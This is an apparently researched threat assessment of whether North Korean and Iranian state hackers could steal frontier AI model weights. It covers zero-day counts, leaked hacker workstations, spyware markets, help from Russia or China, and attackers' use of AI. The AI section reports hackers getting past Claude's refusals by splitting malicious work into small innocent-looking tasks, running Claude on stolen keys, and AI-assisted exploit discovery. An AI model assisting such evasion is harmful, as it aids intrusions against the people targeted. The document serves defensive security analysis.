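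North Korea's record is stronger evidence against the argument. The Ronin theft of 2022, the Bybit theft of 2025 and the Binance theft of October 2026 all began with hackers deceiving an employee of the victim or its supplier, and none is known to have needed a zero-day at that stage. The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) shows that deception also works on a large scale, describing a North Korean campaign named for its fake job interviews. North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025, when Google attributed no zero-days to the country. The number of zero-days a country uses is a poor guide to how much it can steal from ordinary companies.

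However, the easier methods fail against a company that protects itself well. Stone and colleagues advise organizations to get the basics right first and "Force an attacker to use a zero-day." Hackers have good reason to save zero-days for targets like these, because each use risks exposing the flaw. Lazarus seems to have done this in 2026. It used its Windows zero-day on defence and aerospace companies, but used a published flaw to take over some of the servers that relayed its traffic. The security company Tenable also treats the use of a zero-day as a sign of how much the hackers wanted those targets.

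Model weights behind strong isolation would be this kind of target. RAND's SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence and SL4 for four. If an attacker needed one zero-day for each layer, a theft at SL4 would take four, nearly as many as Google attributed to North Korea in its peak year. Those zero-days would also have to be in software the developer uses. The servers that train and run large models mostly use Linux rather than Windows, and the barriers around them depend on network equipment and virtualization software. China has a much longer public record of exploiting zero-days in those products. Counts of zero-days are therefore more relevant to a well-protected AI developer than to a cryptocurrency exchange.

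Isolation doesn't always force attackers to use zero-days, though. The hackers who reached the South Korean military's internal network in 2016 crossed a connection that a contractor had left open, and attackers with an administrator's stolen credentials can get through several layers that only look independent. Iran would probably find it much harder than China to steal from a developer that avoids these mistakes, and North Korea would find it somewhat harder. North Korea has repeatedly developed or obtained zero-days, and it could concentrate on a single company's software for a year. It could also buy exploits it can't develop.

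## What leaks from the hackers' own machines show

Counts of zero-days, like victims' reports, include only attacks that somebody noticed. Occasionally an outsider gets into the hackers' own computers, or finds files they left on an open server, and can see attacks that the victims missed. Since 2019 this has happened to several groups linked to North Korea and Iran. The files show that some of the hackers chose weak passwords, left servers open and, in one case, infected themselves with their own malware. These mistakes don't prove that an AI developer that watches its network closely would soon catch such hackers.

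### The workstation published in Phrack

The most detailed leak appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack in August 2025. In *APT Down*, Saber and cyb0rg (2025) released about 9 gigabytes of data they had copied in June from a state hacker's workstation and a server he rented for phishing. They believed he belonged to Kimsuky and called him KIM. They did not explain how they got in, but Saber said they found him "by accident", according to The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea’s Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025).

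KIM protected his own systems badly. He stored working passwords in a Word document, and one was a pattern of neighbouring keyboard keys. The control page of his phishing tool had a password prompt, but anyone who knew a fixed value in its code could open the page without a password.

His access to other people's systems was far more impressive. He had the source code of the South Korean foreign ministry's email platform and tools for querying Onnara, the government's internal document system. He also had thousands of files containing the certificates officials use to log in and sign documents, and had written a program to crack their passwords. He seems to have reached the mobile operator LG Uplus by first hacking a company that supplied its login security. One of his backdoors could hide its files and connections on Linux servers, including the kind used for large models.

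The editorial *E-government holes* says data leaked from Onnara for about three years, along with about 650 certificates. South Korea's interior ministry learned of the intrusion from the intelligence service only in mid-July 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety*. Phrack had warned the military's counterintelligence command a month earlier, so the discovery may have started with that warning. The intruder got in through the system officials use to work from home, presumably with stolen certificates, and would have looked like an official. The ministry added phone confirmation to that system on August 4.

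It is doubtful that KIM was North Korean. Saber and cyb0rg connected him to North Korea through his Korean system settings, his targets and web domains that other researchers had linked to Kimsuky. But he translated Korean into Chinese, took the Chinese Dragon Boat holiday off and looked at Taiwanese government websites. Saber and cyb0rg cautiously concluded that he was Chinese and worked for both China and North Korea.

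Most security companies that examined the files also leaned towards China. AhnLab's *Larva-25010* concludes that he did not speak Korean but had worked with Kimsuky, while S2W's *Detailed Analysis of Phrack’s APT Down* (2025) finds him unlikely to be directly associated with the group. Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* (2025) considers him slightly more likely to have served Chinese interests than North Korean ones. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* describes a mixture of North Korean aims and Chinese resources. He regularly worked from nine to five Pyongyang time, which is eight to four in Beijing, so his hours don't settle the matter.

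The workstation is therefore weak evidence of North Korea's skill. It may be better evidence about China, since KIM also had an exploit for Ivanti's VPN software that closely matched one used by a Chinese espionage group. If he was Chinese, carelessness is also common among hackers from China, a country that partial security is not expected to stop.

Kimsuky itself kept working. Enki White Hat's *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia* describes several of its campaigns from the first half of 2026. *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group also targeted Ukrainian experts later that year, though most of the attacks that researchers saw failed. If KIM was not a member, these campaigns don't show whether he stopped.

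### Leaks from North Korea's fake workers and job interviewers

Leaks about North Korea's fake remote workers are easier to attribute. In August 2025 ZachXBT, a cryptocurrency crime investigator, described data that an unnamed source had taken from one worker's device. According to CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities*, the worker belonged to a team of five that had 30 false identities and organized its schedules and budgets with Google's ordinary office tools. WIRED's *Leak Reveals the Workaday Lives of North Korean IT Scammers* describes another set of records, which covered 12 groups of about a dozen workers each, under a "master boss".

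In April 2026 ZachXBT published records from a server where such workers reported their earnings. An unnamed source had again supplied the data, according to ForkLog's *Password ‘123456’ exposes a DPRK IT-worker network in crypto*. The server had 390 accounts, and several users had never changed the default password. Traffic fell sharply after the leak, but investigators found a related site registered in January, so the workers may have moved.

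The security company DTEX found that the server's administrators had also distributed 43 training modules on taking programs apart and exploiting their flaws. These skills are more advanced than building websites, and the training suggests that North Korea wants some of these workers to become capable hackers. When somebody impersonated the administrator to send the workers malware, some of them noticed and warned the others.

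On August 6, 2026, Vangelis Stykas, a Greek security researcher, disclosed a much longer intrusion at the Black Hat conference. He said he had spent 22 months inside the servers of a North Korean campaign that infects programmers' computers, largely through fake job interviews. *INSIDE THE MACHINE*, cyberwarrior76's analysis of his findings, explains that he got in because the operators had infected their own computers with the malware they used on victims. He could read their chat channels and source code, and found about five terabytes of stolen data.

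The most quoted figure, 1,640 affected companies, is inferred from files on the hackers' servers. Stykas confirmed that stolen credentials still worked at more than 175 organizations, which is a firmer figure. The five-terabyte total averages about 3 gigabytes for each of the 1,640 companies, so it doesn't show that the hackers could copy something as large as a frontier model from one victim. Stykas has not published his method or data, and outsiders can't check how typical his material was.

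The hackers took cryptocurrency and ignored almost everything else. At a children's hospital, they fully controlled a system holding millions of people's health records but left the records alone. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, warned that North Korean spies could take over such access as soon as someone gave it to them. If the hackers had already broken into an AI developer or one of its suppliers and found little they wanted, it could therefore become a valuable target without another break-in.

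By March 2026, victims whom Stykas had warned were removing the hackers' access, and the hackers reportedly still didn't realize someone was inside their servers. They were extremely negligent, yet they had kept working credentials at well over a hundred organizations. North Korean hacking as a whole did not pause after his talk. TraderTraitor, a different group, robbed Binance 12 weeks later.

### Iran's training videos and personnel files

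*New research exposes Iranian threat group operations*, by Wikoff and Emerson of IBM, describes more than 40 gigabytes of files that an Iranian group uploaded to a misconfigured server in May 2020. IBM links the group to Charming Kitten, a name that overlaps with APT42. Some of the files were training videos in which an operator logged in to one email account after another and showed how to export the contacts, photos and stored documents.

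Other videos showed real thefts from the personal accounts of a member of the US Navy and a Greek naval officer. The operator deleted emails warning of suspicious logins, then tried the victims' passwords on at least 75 websites, including a pizza delivery service. When an account required multifactor login, he gave up and tried another. IBM found no evidence that he had the victims' passwords for their military networks.

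The videos are now a poor guide to what the group can do, because by 2025 APT42's fake login pages were collecting second-step codes as well as passwords. Publication of the videos didn't make the group much more careful. Wikoff, Emerson and Gao found in *Itg18* in 2021 that it was still leaving stolen files on open servers. IBM had seen almost two terabytes of them since 2018, including roughly 120 gigabytes from about 20 people close to Iran's reformist movement. The researchers inferred that the group had a large staff because it did so much by hand.

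In spring 2019, someone using the name Lab Dookhtegan posted the source code for the tools of a different Iranian group, APT34, on Telegram, along with the names of alleged Iranian intelligence officers. How the leaker got the material is still unclear, and an insider could have taken it. Palo Alto Networks found nearly 13,000 stolen logins in the files, so most of the harm to victims had happened before the leak. FireEye reported that by late June APT34 was using new malware and posing on LinkedIn as a member of Cambridge University.

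The most revealing Iranian leak came in October 2025, when a group calling itself Kitten Busters posted internal files from the hacking unit Charming Kitten on GitHub. Ynet's *Iran's 'Department 40'* reports that the group had broken into the unit's entire network. The security company CloudSEK identified the unit as Department 40 of the IRGC's intelligence organization. CloudSEK could not verify everything in the leak but judged it authentic with high confidence, partly because payments in the files matched the Bitcoin ledger and some of the leaked passwords still worked.

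The unit was run like an office. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes quotas and supervisor-signed monthly reviews listing each operator's hours, completed tasks and phishing success rate. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* says that renting a server required a written request, a stated cost in euros and a supervisor's approval. The targets were in Lebanon, Kuwait, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Iran itself.

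Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed* found that the unit's reports covered hacking into organizations and extracting data from their devices, as well as the phishing that outsiders had thought was nearly all it did. This supports the view that Iran's public record understates its abilities, although staff with quotas have an obvious reason to exaggerate in their reports. North Korean hackers may also exaggerate. The hackers behind the PHP2Shell scanning of October 2026 claimed in a closed online channel to have 581 targets, but CYFIRMA could verify only 216, according to 이 (2026), in *北 해킹조직 라자루스, 한국 서버 30곳 공격 표적…금융·정부기관 겨냥*.

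Monthly quotas also push operators towards easy victims. An operator who must report successes every month would find it hard to spend half a year on one AI developer, unless his superiors exempted him. They could grant the exemption quickly, but a unit that has worked this way for years would take longer to change its habits and skills.

Charming Kitten left servers running with working passwords for weeks after the leak. In November 2025, Israel's National Digital Agency was still describing an APT42 campaign against senior officials, though different staff may have run it.

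### Would an AI developer catch careless hackers?

The case for optimism is that people who can't secure their own servers will probably make mistakes on someone else's. Stealing weights takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them could expose the thief. Some of the carelessness also goes well beyond a few individuals, since the Iranian files covered a whole department and Stykas read the shared channels of a large campaign.

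However, most of the mistakes were ones that a victim could not have seen.

| Mistake | Where it came to light | Could a victim have noticed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or default passwords on the hackers' systems | Phrack and the payment server | No |
| Stolen files on an open server | IBM's discoveries | Only by finding the server |
| Running malware on the operators' own computers | Stykas's intrusion | No |
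| Malware traffic with a standard, recognizable label | Analysis of Stykas's findings | Yes |
| A backdoor that responds to a fixed signal | Phrack | Possibly, by testing its own servers |

The hackers were often more careful about what victims might see than about their own machines. The Iranian operator deleted login warnings, and KIM's phishing site blocked visits from security companies. Carelessness about one doesn't reliably predict carelessness about the other. TraderTraitor revealed an address in Pyongyang during the JumpCloud attack, but it erased its malware at Safe before robbing Bybit.

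The leaks are also a biased sample. If half of a country's hacking teams were careless, and a careless team were ten times as likely to expose itself, about 91 percent (10/11) of the exposed teams would be careless. Outsiders who judged by the leaks would badly underestimate the other half. A government would presumably give an operation against a frontier developer to one of its better teams.

Russian and Chinese hackers make similar mistakes. Dutch intelligence got into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera, according to the newspaper de Volkskrant. In 2018 the Dutch caught Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with a taxi receipt from near the officers' headquarters. Internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, appeared on GitHub in 2024. Few people would conclude from these mistakes that an AI developer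 could easily stop Russia or China, so the same kind of evidence can't justify confidence that one could easily stop North Korea or Iran.

In nearly all the North Korean and Iranian cases, the hackers were exposed after they had copied something. A company can still change stolen passwords at that point, but a developer can't undo the theft of its model weights. Exposure would help the developer only if an intelligence agency were inside the hackers' systems at the time and warned it before the copying finished. North Korea's and Iran's poor security makes such a warning more likely, but a developer can't know whether any agency is watching.

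## Hired hackers, commercial spyware, and help from Russia or China

North Korea and Iran could buy hacking tools, hire outside hackers, or get help from Russia or China. If such help were easy to get, judging the two countries by what their own hackers have done would understate the danger to an AI developer.

### What a spyware vendor sells

Commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments, secretly copies what is on a phone. The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, from a group of companies called Intellexa. The vendor finds or buys flaws in phone software and turns them into an exploit. It also supplies a way to deliver the exploit, either a link that the target has to open or a message that infects the phone without any action by the target. The customer's staff choose a target and read the copied data. When Apple or Google fixes a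 flaw, the vendor looks for another. A government can therefore use exploits that none of its own hackers could write.

Intellexa asked €8 million for the ability to spy on ten phones at a time, according to a leaked offer that Google described in 2024. Spyware that survived a restart cost another €3 million, and permission to attack phones in five foreign countries another €1.2 million. The full package would cost more than the $10 million that RAND allows for an entire OC4 operation, but North Korea has stolen enough cryptocurrency to pay for it many times over.

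Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Vietnam appears to be one of them. In October 2023, Amnesty International and a group of news organizations reported that Intellexa had sold its technology to Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security. An account on X had posted links to Intellexa's Predator spyware in replies to members of the US Congress and European officials, and Amnesty thought people working for Vietnam were probably behind it. Nobody has confirmed that any of the targets' phones were infected. Whoever ran the account posted links to a very expensive exploit where anyone could see them, so buying a tool doesn't provide the skill to use it well.

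Spyware on an AI developer employee's phone would give a spy the employee's messages, location and some passwords, and perhaps the codes or approval prompts used for multifactor login. The spy could also switch on the microphone in a meeting. Spyware is therefore better suited to stealing research ideas than model weights, which would not be on the phone. In a theft of weights, it would help mainly with initial access, which North Korea and Iran are already good at.

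### Why North Korea and Iran are not known customers

Neither North Korea nor Iran appears on public lists of spyware buyers. Israeli vendors need an export license from their defence ministry, which would not approve a sale to Iran. The United States put NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021 and added Intellexa companies in 2023, although neither was accused of selling to North Korea. A vendor caught selling to North Korea would probably lose its banks and most of its other customers. A middleman could hide the buyer at first, but vendors often install and support their systems, which would give them many chances to find out who was using them.

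Iran's security services seem to build much of what they need. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two Iranian units that used Claude to develop surveillance tools. One was a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times utility and collected people's identities from social networks. Anthropic also caught a commercial vendor, S2T, building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, probably for Arabic-speaking customers. This fits the idea that spyware companies help others spy on Iran rather than sell to it, but Iran may also build its own tools because no foreign company can switch them off.

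### How exploits spread beyond the first buyer

Export rules apply to the first sale, and vendors and governments can lose control of an exploit after that. In February 2025 Google captured parts of an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna that a surveillance vendor's customer was using. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used the same kit on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals in China had put it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) found 23 exploits in the kit. Google could not establish how the kit had spread, but suggested there is an active market for second-hand zero-day exploits.

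The kit may have come from an American defence contractor. VPNCentral's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* cites a TechCrunch report that researchers trace the kit to Trenchant, a division of L3Harris. Trenchant's former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling stolen hacking tools to a Russian broker. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, far less than the price of Intellexa's package. It is unclear whether he sold Coruna, and his case doesn't explain how criminals in China got it.

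If those criminals could get Coruna, North Korea probably could too. The criminals' malware used the word "lazarus" to generate backup web addresses, but anyone could have chosen that word, so it isn't evidence of a link to North Korea.

Second-hand exploits tend to arrive late, though. The newest iPhone software that Coruna could attack came out in December 2023, and Apple fixed one of the flaws it needed in January 2024. The kit was about a year out of date when Google first saw it, and nearly two years when the criminals used it. It also stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting. An AI developer that makes its staff update their phones would have been safe from Coruna, although Google warns that attackers can combine its techniques with newer flaws.

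In 2026, Anthropic caught a Russian espionage group that had another iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword. Google had already seen several unrelated groups using it. The Russian group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers, where it prepared malware for phones and Windows computers. AI researchers who travel to conferences would be exposed to the same method.

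### What hired hackers could add

Hack-for-hire firms break into accounts for a fee, often to help one side in a lawsuit or business dispute. In one of the best-documented cases, Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, pleaded guilty in New York in 2022 and later received an 80-month prison sentence. His clients paid him more than $4.8 million over about five years. He hired hackers, including a group in India, who sent deceptive emails to American climate campaigners and to critics of Wirecard, a German payments company that later collapsed. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked much of this hacking to BellTroX, a small company in Delhi.

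Iran's APT42 already deceives people by email at least as well as these hackers did. A state that hired such a firm would gain extra staff and someone else to blame, but little ability to get through the barriers around a model's weights. The firm might never learn who the real customer was.

Some criminals already target AI companies. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing keys for several companies' models. The group then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group never reached that model, and Anthropic says its own systems were not breached. A stolen key lets a thief send questions to a model but not copy it. Still, a state could buy whatever access such a group found instead of searching for it itself.

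North Korean hackers already get ransomware from criminal gangs. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that one North Korean group has rented ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based gang, since at least February 2025. The North Korean group Andariel used ransomware from Play, a gang that doesn't offer its software openly. The team describes both gangs as criminal organizations rather than arms of the Russian state.

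North Korea also supplies criminals. According to The Record's *North Korea’s Lazarus Group sharing tools with ransomware hackers*, the Gunra ransomware group seems to have gained access to tools and servers used by Lazarus. In 2024 North Korean hackers tried to sell data stolen from NASA and the government of the United Arab Emirates to another gang, Stormous. These dealings bring in money and save effort, but ransomware is of little use for copying model weights.

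### The treaties with Russia

Russia and North Korea signed a strategic partnership treaty in June 2024, and it took effect that December, according to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea Treaty of Comprehensive Strategic Partnership takes effect* (2024). The treaty, as translated in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024), commits each country to help the other militarily if it is attacked. Other articles cover joint work on defence, information technology security, and research in fields including artificial intelligence. The two governments also agree to cooperate against the criminal use of computers, which is at odds with North Korea's own hacking. The treaty doesn't mention joint hacking, but governments would be unlikely to publish such a clause.

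North Korea sent troops to Russia in 2024, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) covers the arms trade between the two countries. Chatham House (2024) argues that their relationship was mainly transactional but became strategic and ideological as the war in Ukraine continued.

Iran got a weaker treaty from Russia, a 20-year agreement signed in January 2025 that covers intelligence sharing and military cooperation but includes no mutual defence pact (Isachenkov, 2025, *Russia and Iran sign a partnership treaty to deepen their ties*). Parts of it deal with cybersecurity and internet regulation, according to The Record's *Iran and Russia deepen cyber ties with new agreement* (2025). It came into force in October 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the treaty creates no direct obligations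 and mostly formalizes ties that had grown since 2022. Announcements of such agreements are poor evidence of what a partner will deliver. Iran's 25-year agreement with China, signed in 2021, gave rise to myths about $400 billion of Chinese investment, according to Carnegie.

### Shelter and connections compared with skills

North Korea's national network has only 1,024 internet addresses, so its hackers need connections elsewhere. Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations* traced some of their activity to five Russian address ranges, several of them registered in Khasan, a town a mile from the North Korean border. The ranges belong to the network of TransTelecom, a Russian company that has provided North Korea's second internet connection since 2017. The hackers used these addresses to log in to dozens of rented servers, contact programmers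 through job sites and access cryptocurrency services.

Trend Micro considers deliberate cooperation with Russian organizations plausible, with low to medium confidence. Russia's security services can monitor traffic on the country's networks, so they probably know about and tolerate at least some of this activity, but that is very different from training the hackers or giving them exploits.

The same is true of China. The Monitoring Team found that North Korea relies heavily on Chinese infrastructure and middlemen, and has laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks. Since 2023, the team's member governments have given China names, bank details and other information about some of the people involved, and China has not indicated that it acted on this information. Two employees of a company in Shenzhen helped North Korean hackers plan cryptocurrency thefts, but the team doesn't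 say that they worked for the Chinese government. North Korea's use of Chinese infrastructure doesn't by itself show government support, since North Korea has also used servers in the Netherlands.

Evidence that Russian and North Korean state hackers work together is thin. On July 24, 2025, the security company Gen Digital blocked a server it had found while tracking Gamaredon, a group that Ukraine links to Russia's security service, the FSB. Four days later it found malware from the North Korean group Lazarus on the same server. Gen Digital's *Alliances of convenience* (2025) concludes with moderate confidence that the groups collaborated, but says the server's IP address could belong to a proxy or VPN. Hosting companies also rent the same address to one customer after another, so a single shared address seems too little to support moderate confidence.

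Two cases suggest more valuable help, though neither is firmly established. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023, citing unnamed people, that Russia had probably given Iran software for hacking phones. The workstation files published in Phrack may show that a Chinese hacker who had an exploit for VPN software was working with Kimsuky.

| Kind of help | Evidence | What it would add to a theft of weights |
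|---|---|---|
| Shelter and internet connections | Strong for North Korea, in both China and Russia | A safer place to work and somewhere to send a very large file |
| Money laundering | Strong for North Korea, mainly in China | Money to spend on the operation |
| Criminals' tools | Good for North Korea | Little |
| Servers shared with Russian state hackers | One address in July 2025 | Little by itself |
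| Exploits or training from a government | An anonymous report about Iran and an ambiguous leak about North Korea | Possibly a way through barriers they could not cross alone |

### Would Moscow or Beijing help steal a frontier model?

If an AI developer hired a North Korean using a false name, but his government's hackers could not get from his laptop to the weights, Russia could supply a zero-day exploit for the equipment in between. Weights are much easier to share than stolen money because both countries could keep a complete copy. North Korea would take most of the blame, but it is already so heavily sanctioned that it has little left to lose. Russia has given North Korea military equipment in return for troops and ammunition, so it might well trade for access to a frontier developer too. Trend Micro thinks that handing access to groups more interested in espionage would be a logical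 next step in any cooperation between the two countries.

However, Russia would take a large risk for something it might be able to steal alone. An exploit can become worthless once somebody notices it, and a partner that offers stolen NASA data to criminals might also sell a model or let it leak. North Korea's hackers have broken into a Russian missile maker, so Russian intelligence has good reason not to trust them with its best tools. Russia's own hackers are also capable of stealing technology. The group that used hotel Wi-Fi stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

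China has even less need of a partner, because it has a much longer record of exploiting network equipment than North Korea or Iran and more people to assign to the job. North Korean hackers have also attacked Chinese companies, including the investment firm Fenbushi Capital in December 2024. A frontier model would be most valuable to China if few other countries had it, and China might not want North Korea, an unpredictable neighbour, to have one at all.

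Russia or China would therefore probably prefer to steal the weights without a partner. The most likely exception is a narrow trade in which North Korea or Iran already has access that Russia or China lacks. Partial security is expected to fail against Russia and China anyway, so their help would mainly increase the number of countries with a copy of the weights.

### When one state hijacks another's hackers

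Russia has also used Iranian hackers' work without permission. In October 2019 British and American agencies said that Turla, a group linked to the FSB, had stolen Iranian hacking tools, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge. Turla searched the internet for computers where Iranian hackers had installed a backdoor, then tried to use those backdoors. It also got into the Iranians' control servers and copied stolen passwords, program code and lists of victims. Symantec had reported a few months earlier that Turla had taken over servers belonging to APT34, one of Iran's main espionage groups.

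Turla attacked targets in more than 35 countries this way, and most of the victims would have thought Iran was responsible. In December 2024, Microsoft and the network company Lumen reported that Turla had done much the same to hackers based in Pakistan. An AI developer that found an Iranian backdoor on its network could not assume that only Iran had used it.

If North Korean or Iranian hackers stole a model's weights, others could then steal the weights from them. Both countries' hackers have repeatedly left their own servers poorly protected, and the weights would be an obvious target. Russia, for example, might soon have a copy of a frontier model that Iran stole, even if it had not helped with the theft.

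## How much AI models add to these states' skill

A mid-tier state that can't get exploits or training from Russia or China can turn to an AI model instead. Security companies and AI developers have caught North Korean and Iranian hackers doing this, mostly to work faster and reach more targets. Anthropic argues that AI has largely closed the gap between state hackers and individuals working alone. Partial security relies on mid-tier states lacking some of the skills that China and Russia have, so it would be much less useful if AI models could supply those skills.

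### North Korean hackers' use of AI

In May 2026, Google reported that Andariel, which it calls APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thought this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. The method suits Andariel, which relies heavily on known flaws. But Google did not link the prompts to a particular break-in or say that Andariel had found a new flaw this way.

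Kimsuky seems to be at an earlier stage. Genians, a South Korean security company, examined servers that the group used to control its malware and found three programs that let the group run AI models on its own machines. The hackers had set up one program to answer questions using a collection of documents, which could help them sort stolen files. They had also collected speech-to-text software and components for building AI agents. An AI company can't monitor or ban hackers who run a model themselves.

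The hackers' notes were less impressive. The group had saved beginners' tutorials in Korean, and one member translated a question about Microsoft's antivirus software into English with Google Translate before pasting it into ChatGPT. Genians concluded that the group was still learning to use existing models, and found no sign that it was training its own. Nobody has independently verified these findings, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026).

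AI has already helped less skilled North Koreans reach many victims. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a group that posed as recruiters and sent programmers coding tests containing malware. The group, which seems to have about 31 operators, infected 2,726 computers and copied details of 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets. The wallets it recorded in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million, but Hutchins could not establish how much the group stole.

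The group used AI to build websites for fake companies, create photos of their supposed executives and write two new hacking tools. Its main malware had already existed for some time, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the group's success. OpenAI told Hutchins's employer, Expel, that the group had made limited use of ChatGPT and that OpenAI "did not identify any novel capabilities".

Hutchins had argued that AI would do little for unskilled malware writers, because it would reproduce well-known techniques that security software already detects. This case partly changed his mind. Most of the victims used personal computers with little protection, but in the few cases he saw on work computers, leading security products did not detect the malware at first. He thinks it blended in because it used programming languages that the victims used every day, including Python, which AI researchers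 use constantly.

However, Hutchins saw no attempt to move from the infected computers into company networks. The case is good evidence that AI can help a weak group gain initial access on a large scale, but it doesn't show that such a group could do anything more difficult. More skilled North Korean hackers have abused AI tools inside their victims' networks, including Binance's internal tool and altered Claude Code settings, but they seem to have relied more on the tools' permissions than on the models' abilities.

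In November 2026 Google also reported finding an AI exploit-writing system on an exposed server. The system, exploit_agent, used several language models to write and run exploits without a person preparing each attack, according to Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response*. EconoTimes describes it as separate from the suspected North Korean activity in the same Google update, so it shouldn't count as a North Korean case.

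AI hacking tools are easy to find. The security organization Shadowserver counted about 4,200 instances exposed to the internet (Abdullahi, 2026, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*). Some probably belong to legitimate security testers.

### Iranian hackers' use of Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude includes no North Korean hacking case. This is weak evidence that North Koreans weren't using Claude, because Anthropic published only its most notable cases. According to Hutchins, Anthropic had earlier banned accounts registered by North Korean hackers before they could send a prompt.

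The report includes several Iranian cases besides the two surveillance units that built tools such as a malicious Firefox extension. One hacker used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and to disguise a modified version of a public password-stealing tool. Another used public sources to track US warships and listed known flaws in the communications equipment that ships carry.

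A third hacker used free accounts to build malware that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. He also designed scripts to take login tokens from a victim's computer and use them to download the victim's Microsoft 365 mailbox. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic found that he used Claude to build and test his tools rather than to carry out attacks.

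The mailbox scripts are the most relevant to an AI developer. Physical security keys would protect its staff from APT42's fake login pages, but they wouldn't stop a hacker from using a token stolen from someone who has already logged in. To steal the token, the hacker would first need to get malware onto the employee's computer. A competent programmer could have written all of these tools without AI, so AI seems to help Iran mainly by doing the work of extra programmers.

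### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic draws a much stronger conclusion from its cases as a whole: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argues that AI has largely removed states' advantage in skilled staff and specialized tools, and that attackers now differ mainly in what they want. If this is right, RAND's tiers of attacker are no longer very useful.

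The best example is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and related organizations in spring 2026. He worked alone and ran Claude for a month on access keys stolen from its customers, so he paid nothing for the AI he used. He broke into at least 14 of his 42 targets. He entered at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw (a zero-day) in WordPress, a program for running websites. RAND's OC2 attacker is also one person working for several weeks, but few people would have expected such a person to have a zero-day.

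The work of a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates is more relevant to stealing model weights. The group had Claude search the software of network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Many of them may have been useless, but the group developed working exploits for several kinds of network and security equipment. In North Korea's best year, Google attributed only five zero-days to it, none of them in network equipment. North Korea could presumably copy the group's method.

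Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters used Claude in attacks that included the theft of more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. A large model's weights can take up about a terabyte, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the technology company was watching for large transfers. In another case, the criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

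Most of these victims were probably much easier to break into than a frontier developer's most protected servers. AI mainly made the attacks cheaper and faster. Anthropic says the attackers used familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, and that people still chose the targets.

Using AI to attack many systems at once can achieve little. In a case that Cisco's security researchers published in December 2026, a group they call UAT-10147 used tools built with AI to scan more than 650,000 systems, but its confirmed break-ins relied on old flaws that already had fixes, according to ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026). On one type of server, it managed to run commands on 24 of 13,028 machines, or about 0.2 percent. That can be enough for a criminal, but a state that wants one company's weights gains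 little from access to other companies' servers, even thousands of them.

The observed cases therefore support a narrower claim than Anthropic's. AI lets a few people do work that used to take a team, but there is much less evidence that it gets weak attackers past strong defences. The evidence is also already dated, since Anthropic's cases end in August 2026. The company found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

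### What AI adds after the first break-in

North Korean hackers have repeatedly broken into employees' computers, and the main doubt is whether they could move from there through a well-protected network. A group that deceived one engineer and then used an AI model to carry out the rest of the attack might get further than its own skills would allow.

Criminals appear to have already used AI to find a kind of flaw that could help at this stage. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. The exploit let anyone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular server-management program. Google said it may have stopped the criminals before they could use it.

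One program's developers wrote an exception that undermined their own login rule. Conventional testing tools tend to miss such mistakes because they mostly check for crashes and mishandled input, but an AI model can read the code and detect the contradiction. Flaws like this would suit North Korean and Iranian hackers, who are good at stealing passwords.

However, Google also found that leading models still struggled with the complicated rules that large companies use to control what each account may do. AI developers rely on such rules to prevent most of their staff from accessing the weights. The rules can be weak, as they were at the company whose cloud systems criminals took over in three hours. Newer models may also be better at getting around them.

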